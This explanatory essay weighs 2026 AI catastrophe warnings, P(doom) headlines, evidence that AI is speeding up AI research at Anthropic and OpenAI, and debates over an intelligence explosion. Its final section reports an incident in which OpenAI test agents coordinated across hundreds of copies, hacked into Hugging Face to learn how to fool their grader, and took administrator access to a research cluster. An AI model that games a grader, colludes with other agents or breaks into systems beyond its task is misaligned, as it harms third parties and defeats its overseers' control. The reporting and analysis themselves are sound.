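In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest. He was describing what AI might be able to do, so he could be right even if no attack happens by then. Evaluators could test this ability by releasing agents into a sealed copy of a large network and checking whether the agents can find unknown flaws, spread without human help and survive attempts to remove them.

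The damage Amodei described, hundreds of billions of dollars, would be unprecedented but not absurd. The US government put the cost of NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017 and one of the most expensive ever, at about $10 billion. Amodei's figure is at least twenty times that, but he was describing an attack by software that could keep changing its methods. Of the four warnings considered here, his describes the least severe harm and is the easiest to test.

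Noah Smith made a far larger claim when he introduced the guest post by Fist and Khan. He wrote that he sees "a substantial chance" of AI designing "superviruses" that wipe out most of the world's population in the next ten or twenty years. He added that this isn't science fiction, because AI can already design viruses not found in nature.

Smith's claim about today's AI is true. In 2025, researchers in California used an AI model trained on genomes to design new viruses, and some of them worked. But those viruses infect bacteria, and the researchers based them on a small, well-understood natural one. A virus that killed most people would have to spread between humans, kill most of those it infected and spread despite quarantines and vaccines. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 3 per cent of the world's population. Smith may be right that AI will make such a deadly virus possible, but the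 evidence he cites in that passage shows only that AI can design working viruses that infect bacteria. His prediction can't be checked against actual deaths until sometime between 2036 and 2046, but researchers could use harmless viruses to test much sooner whether AI helps people without laboratory training to make one.

| Warning | What someone could check | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Their beliefs, in an anonymous survey | Now |
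| Christiano: a reasonable chance of mass deaths or an overthrown government | Whether it happens | May 2027 |
| Amodei: AI agents might be able to take over the internet | Their ability, on a sealed network | March to September 2027 |
| Smith: a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses kill most people | Whether AI helps novices make harmless viruses | Now |
| | Whether the deaths happen | 2036 to 2046 |

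These dates partly address a complaint by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they objected that the AI safety community has no standard argument or unifying text for them to answer. A prediction of extinction with no date can't be refuted, because the extinction could always come later. The warnings of 2026 are easier to test, though less so than their dates suggest. If someone announced a 10 per cent chance of disaster every six months, and the estimate was correct each time, there would still be a 35 per cent chance of five years passing without a disaster.

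### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who predict extinction have misunderstood intelligence. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that they build long chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". In 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and answered with an open letter in the magazine Quillette.

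Pinker's first argument, quoted in Alexander's reply, is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a summary in the Chinese technology press, he added that some scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips.

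Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent still, and that at some point one will surpass humans. His argument doesn't depend on anything more precise. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper, which argued that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake may be longer than a person but not as tall, yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

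Alexander also cites evidence that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, birds and primates. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the differences between AI models' scores on a benchmark. Alexander accepts that current models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but he argues that if models keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the tasks they now do worst.

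This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to AI. But benchmarks mostly measure problems that a model can solve by thinking, and a common factor in those scores doesn't show that thinking can replace experiments. An AI trying to design Smith's virus would still have to find out whether it worked. Pinker's point about domination needs a different answer. Carlsmith argued that an AI could seek power without any love of it, because power helps with almost any goal.

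#### The record of Pinker's forecasts

Alexander argues that Pinker has found it implausible at every stage that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. He traces this back to 2019, when GPT-2 was new. The dispute became public in 2022. In *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, Aaronson (2022) introduced the exchange by noting that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One blunder was failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and says Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially".

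An opponent chose these examples, but IT之家 reports that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. His record is a good reason to discount his views on what AI will be unable to do. It is a much weaker reason to discount his views on whether a very capable AI would harm people, because he has made no failed forecast about that.

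Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and human control. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and favours an international agreement to slow down. An embedded evaluator would be useful to both men.

### Overstatement by sceptics

People can also exaggerate safety. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and found that each would require human action and that anyone attempting extinction would face severe obstacles. They also wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out", but the Los Angeles Times columnist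 who reported their findings told readers flatly that AI is not poised to extinguish humanity.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar jump in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible, and that it would need many more technical innovations, but nobody can count the remaining innovations without knowing how to build it. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan is more careful about certainty. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that came mainly from science fiction and compared it to an alien landing, but he declined to say that it was impossible.

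### The commercial motive

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He thought lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would burden smaller developers. He has also linked such talk to fundraising, because it makes the technology seem powerful. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, by the critic Paris Marx, repeated the charge after Coxon resigned.

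Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is serious. She then hears a warning from someone who would give it with 80 per cent probability if the danger were serious and 20 per cent if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to about 17 per cent. If the speaker profits from fear, and would give the warning with 90 per cent probability if the danger were serious and 75 per cent if it weren't, her estimate should rise only to about 6 per cent. If he would be equally likely to give the warning either way, it should stay at 5 per cent. His motive can therefore justify ignoring the warning, but not lowering her estimate below 5 per cent.

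Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* doubts that the warnings are marketing. The warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations, and they might have harmed the companies' plans to sell shares. That argument looks weaker since Anthropic went public in November, which talk of catastrophe evidently did not prevent.

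Coxon is harder to accuse of having a financial motive. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, so he gave up his stake by leaving two months early, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their price. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can gain in other ways, through podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

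Other resignations count as evidence only if they concern the same danger. The writer Andrew Doyle lists Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that "shiny products" had come before safety, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 to study poetry, declaring that the world was in peril. Neither man mentioned a probability of extinction in his complaint. Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind is even weaker evidence because he left over a military contract, although Shapira put the resignation and Turner's estimate in the same headline, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

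Many people who issue warnings have no shares in an AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and hundreds of academics have given high estimates in anonymous surveys. Nonprofit groups have a smaller financial interest, because urgency helps them raise money. According to Infobae, Gizmodo made that point about Christiano's field but thought it cynical to consider only that.

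Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* asks why people who fear AI keep building it, and suggests that they want the public to accept it as inevitable. Coxon had already given another answer, that Anthropic understands the stakes but believes nobody else will act responsibly, and so feels it must get there first. That reasoning may be wrong or self-serving, but a person can sincerely hold it. Newport considers the extinction claims absurd, but his conversations with people connected to the companies have led him to think that sincere belief drives much of the companies' recklessness.

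Doubts about expertise are more damaging than doubts about motive. Marcus argues that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, such as biology. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assumed the people who make AI must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's criticism of how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. People who train language models do learn how such models misbehave, but that work doesn't teach them how epidemics spread.

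### How P(doom) became a headline

P(*x*) is the standard notation for the probability of *x*. P(doom) began as something of an inside joke among AI researchers and readers of the forum LessWrong, and reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In 2026, Singal still explained to general readers how to pronounce it in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

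Headlines usually leave out the conditions attached to these numbers. In a 2023 podcast, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead at 10 to 20 per cent. He also put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at about 50 per cent. Fortune reported the first figure under the headline *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023), and The Independent reported the second under *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*. A reader who saw only the headlines could have thought that the figures came from two experts who disagreed.

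The same thing could easily happen to his statements from November 2026. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give the chance of a takeover as "something like a coin flip", but only if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Patel says Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That is an estimate of what AI could do. It is consistent with a 4 per cent chance of disaster if such an AI had a one-in-eight chance of actually taking over that year. Reports also differ on the dates. Infobae reported that he saw a material risk within 6 to 12 months, while BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quoted him as saying 6 to 18.

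Journalists also merge separate claims. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, and asked whether there was any point in paying into a pension. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 per cent would fall before the 2030 World Cup, the date the newspaper used. Even a 10 per cent chance by then would be a poor reason to stop saving, because there would still be a 90 per cent chance of needing the money.

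The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and that what people want influences what they expect. She has written that the wide range of published estimates shows "we are clueless". She contrasts one group's estimate of 30.5 per cent with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, but the first is for the death of most of humanity by 2200 and the second is for extinction by 2100. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which would be hard to judge if the predictions contained no information about the world.

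People can also use an estimate to identify themselves. Talking Points Memo mocked AI researchers for introducing themselves as under-10-per-cent or over-50-per-cent people, comparing them to start-up founders pitching fantastic profits to investors. Politicians have mostly reacted to the warnings as a whole, in ways that don't depend on whether the right figure is 5 or 20 per cent. Some called for hearings or a ban, while Trump spoke of a hoax and Beijing of fearmongering.

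### Distraction, fatalism and violence

The Los Angeles Times column argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as pollution from data centres and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in a 2025 paper. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout.

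That is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from seeing months of front-page coverage. The experiments also didn't measure how editors allocate space or how legislators allocate time. Both are limited, so if a parliament holds only one AI hearing in a year and devotes it to extinction, it can't use that hearing to discuss data centres.

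The YouGov poll of October 2025 suggests that fear of extinction is already common among Americans, but a very high P(doom) can discourage people from acting. If disaster is certain whatever anyone does, there is no reason to accept the burdens of a policy meant to prevent it. Christiano avoids this problem by giving a conditional estimate, about 50 per cent at full speed and much less if companies slow down, so listeners can see that their choices matter. Someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent can also make the estimate conditional, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they say a global ban could prevent the disaster.

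Certainty may also make violence seem justified to a few people. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and a second attack followed. According to Shapira in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, the man accused of the first attack had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group, and posted about 30 messages there. Shapira, himself a member, said that when the man hinted at taking matters into his own hands, others told him clearly that they didn't do that.

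Shapira's guest, the investor Steven Balik, blamed writers such as Yudkowsky, who argued in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, which is different from encouraging individuals to attack people. But a reader who believes that a few named executives are about to kill his family may not observe that distinction.

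We can't tell from one attack how much such warnings contribute to violence, and keeping quiet about a real danger could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The attack would have made no sense even if the attacker's beliefs were true. Several companies in at least two countries are building frontier models, and none of them would stop because someone had hurt the head of another company.

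## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Paul Christiano's fear of a disaster within six months and the July letter's request for tools to slow automated research both depend on the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. If the loop is strong, a model that seems safe in January might have a dangerous successor by the summer, and a government that waited for clear evidence might have no time left to act. If the loop is weak, warnings that give us only months are probably exaggerated, and laws and alignment research have longer to catch up. The strength of the loop matters for deciding whether to slow down and for judging how near the danger is, but much less for judging whether a very capable AI would harm people.

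### The condition for an explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

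Good's conclusion needs a further condition, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Even if a machine can design a better one, each improvement may still take longer than the last. Progress speeds up by itself only if each gain in AI's abilities multiplies research output by more than it multiplies the research needed for the next gain.

Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and every improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how many months each improvement takes if it needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, and if it needs 1.8 times as much.

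| Growth in research needed | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1.8 times | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 61.9 |

The arithmetic in the first row implies infinitely many improvements within five years, though a shortage of chips or electricity would end the process sooner. In the second row, progress slows even though AI helps just as much, but without that help the fifth improvement would take more than ten years instead of two. Both rows leave out the extra chips and staff that companies add every year, which can keep progress steady even when the feedback loop is weak.

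Economists describe the same condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) showed that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. If a 1 per cent gain in capability adds 0.8 per cent to research output, and each 1 per cent of research output adds 0.5 per cent to capability, the product is 0.4. The original gain then leads to a further 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent and so on, for a total of about 1.7 per cent. If the product were above 1, each round's gain would be larger than the last. Using a rough calculation from existing data, Wu found that the loops are still too weak to sustain acceleration by themselves, but seem to be getting stronger.

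### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development inside a company comes from METR, the nonprofit that Amodei has suggested as a source of embedded evaluators. Its staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it.

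Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, measurements of how efficient its training methods had become, and about 15 interviews with important employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores into one.

METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all their evidence together, the investigators estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on his blog, thezvi, they wrote that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

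The unreleased models are important to this result. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. If AI were speeding up research, we would expect a lasting rise in that rate, although other causes could produce one too. A single jump could come from one good discovery.

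#### How much of it came from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration ("perhaps ≈80%", as quoted by Noahpinion), and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

The 80 per cent is much less certain than the 1.9. METR calculated the 1.9 from scores, but to estimate how much AI contributed, it had to judge how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Even with faster growth in training compute ruled out, other explanations remain, such as more experiments, more staff or better training data.

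People mostly used the models as assistants. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

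In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the company as a whole may be working only about twice as fast. If AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster and does nothing for the rest, the project takes 54 per cent of its original time, so the company works 1.85 times as fast. It spends most of that time on work that AI hasn't sped up, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

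#### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hand other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR admitted that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

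There are reasons to distrust that judgement. Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and the report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when news of rapid progress could attract investors. But METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models. Anthropic could remove evidence but could not change METR's conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, the investigators had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't confirming what they already believed.

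Readers can therefore reasonably believe that Anthropic's scores have risen much faster. They have less reason to accept the 80 per cent figure, because even people who saw the hidden evidence disagreed about how to interpret it.

### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's speed

In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's doubling measures something different from these figures, so it need not contradict them.

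METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress with Anthropic's earlier rate, whatever the cause of the change. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 1.9. If AI caused 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, the rate without AI's additional help since October 2025 would have been 1.18 (1.9 minus 0.72). That help would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 divided by 1.18), which is well short of a doubling. Applying the same 80 per cent to METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a range of about 1.4 to 2.1.

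However, AI was already helping researchers before October 2025, and the old rate of progress includes that help. If AI had already sped up progress by 25 per cent, its total effect by October 2026 would be a speedup of 1.6 times 1.25, or about 2. Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's speed depends on how much it was contributing a year earlier, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

The August statement may also have understated the acceleration when Anthropic made it. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat.

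Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Dean Ball's essay *Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional, notes that the company told investors a few days before METR's report that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and the policy, and thought Anthropic had already met it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

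### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller acceleration. Its *Research acceleration* report of 18 November used an internal version of the Epoch index. According to a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the models OpenAI tracks had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which created the index, had measured 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 per cent higher than Epoch's, compared with METR's figure of 90 per cent for Anthropic.

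Even the 17 per cent is doubtful, because OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version of the index than on Epoch's. The comparison could also miss a recent acceleration, since a few fast months at the end would barely change an average over more than a year. OpenAI also suspended some of its most advanced training in the summer and autumn for safety reasons, which may have lowered its rate.

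Part of the gap between the companies may come from Anthropic's slow start. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the frontier. METR also warned that the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. One possible explanation is that Anthropic released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Anthropic didn't release one until February 2025, so its public models lacked the ability for more than half of METR's comparison period.

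If that explains the whole difference, Anthropic's 1.9 partly reflects a delayed change that its competitors had already gone through. Epoch AI dates an earlier industry-wide acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, and links it to reasoning models and new training methods rather than to AI doing research. Progress on an index can therefore nearly double in speed without a feedback loop. But the steady public trend doesn't rule out a loop inside the companies, because it excludes the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate.

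#### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes the work itself in more detail than Anthropic has. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight. Some of the increase may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for the agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) noted.

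Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write the code that runs finished models. The tasks they do badly could limit the whole process, because a company needs every kind of work done to build its next model.

By October, each OpenAI researcher was also running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* cautions that more activity does not prove faster scientific progress. OpenAI's index rose modestly despite this increase, which is consistent with each additional hour of agent work contributing less than the one before.

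People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said they developed some ideas for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These accounts rely on employees' memories, but a coding tool that starts to contribute ideas could speed up AI development more than one that only writes code faster.

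### What benchmark scores miss

Benchmarks need questions with checkable answers, which much of research lacks. For this reason, METR limited its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Skill at choosing which experiment to run, or at noticing that a promising result came from a mistake, hardly affects a benchmark index. Wu therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, which raise scores on tests of AI research, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A company could quickly improve the narrow kind without making its AI much better at anything else.

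The AECI can also understate progress. METR saw signs that it had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. A small gain in reliability might add only a point or two to an index, yet let a company leave an agent working overnight without supervision.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, has tried to measure how far benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities. He estimated the longest tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Using records of real work, he got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability indexes and METR's benchmark tasks were about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer.

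Naam's figure of 16 minutes and OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent success on two-to-four-hour tasks describe the same company. They differ so much mainly because Naam requires 80 per cent success. The right success rate to require depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. If a program can test every answer, a researcher could run four agents on a task, and if each had an independent 46 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 91 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's researchers complained that work which looks finished can contain serious mistakes, so checking four plausible answers might take longer than doing the task.

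Naam admits that exponential growth closes such gaps. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months. But he found that real tasks at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was growing.

### The dispute about an intelligence explosion

In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop becomes self-sustaining at a strength of 1, his estimate implies a present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In the simple loop described earlier, that would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster than without the loop.

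METR's central figures imply a stronger feedback loop. If AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and all of that effect comes through the loop, the loop's strength is about 0.4 and would have to be about two and a half times as large to reach 1. This calculation is rough because it treats a single year at one company as a lasting state. Still, someone can accept METR's result without expecting an explosion, because a loop with a constant strength of 0.4 would make progress faster but would not keep accelerating it.

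Naam had also argued in September that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. METR's report weakens that claim, at least for Anthropic. His argument from diminishing returns holds up better. He thinks each increase in AI's abilities adds less to the speed of research than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by studying spending. They found that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. According to Naam, their analysis shows that faster growth in spending and other resources appears to explain much of the acceleration, but it doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because companies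 also spend money on experiments, data and staff. If Garicano and Imas are right, progress will slow when investors stop paying for larger budgets, unless AI becomes better at research first.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon speed up its own development. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing to add four-digit numbers to solving one of the field's most famous open problems. In both fields, he says, an AI can practise on questions with checkable answers, then use persistence and ideas from many areas to find easy discoveries that people have missed. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. An AI working at ten times human speed for all 168 hours of the week would do 42 times the work of someone who works 40 hours, which is close to his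 estimate.

Those extra hours help only with work that the AI can speed up. In the earlier example, where AI speeds up only half of a project, making that half 50 times faster instead of 12 would raise the speedup for the whole project only from 1.85 to 1.96 times. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in minutes, but finding out whether a new training method improves a frontier model may take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel's argument would be much stronger if AI learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, because researchers would then need fewer large ones. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident.

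Companies could also run more automated researchers at once. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents solve many problems faster but do little to help AI solve harder ones, and that this benefit often shrinks very quickly as the number of agents grows. He acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like. If he is right, a million copies of today's models could finish a long list of routine improvements without finding the idea that the next large advance requires.

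Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, meaning that the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work it measured ran without human supervision. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the trend and expected Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But companies automate the easiest work first, and AI may take much longer to learn the last tenth of the tasks than the first nine-tenths.

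Ball worries that people will treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, though researchers have done it for years. He wants laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. METR found a great deal of AI assistance at Anthropic but did not find that humans had lost oversight. Heavy assistance can be hard to distinguish from lost oversight, because a person who approves hundreds of an agent's changes a day may not understand any of them.

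Noah Smith doubts that the dispute matters as much as both sides think. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even without an explosion, because it is already improving so quickly. That is a good reason not to be reassured by Naam's scepticism. Even if Anthropic's models keep improving at twice their old rate and never accelerate again, regulators will have half as long as they once expected to prepare for each new level of capability.

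## Whether misbehaving AI agents are evidence of a coming catastrophe

Rapid progress in AI leads to catastrophe only if very capable models would do enormous harm. The best-studied evidence on whether they might is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that can operate a computer to carry out a task.

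### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

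The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw and told it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were probably impossible to solve that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

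On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a shared system, where other agents found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the rest useful information.

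In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags within hours. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they got each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. In the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited information about the grader as a reason, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. They were wrong about the grader, since OpenAI's version checked only the flag, and they could have had full marks without attacking anyone.

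The known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data.

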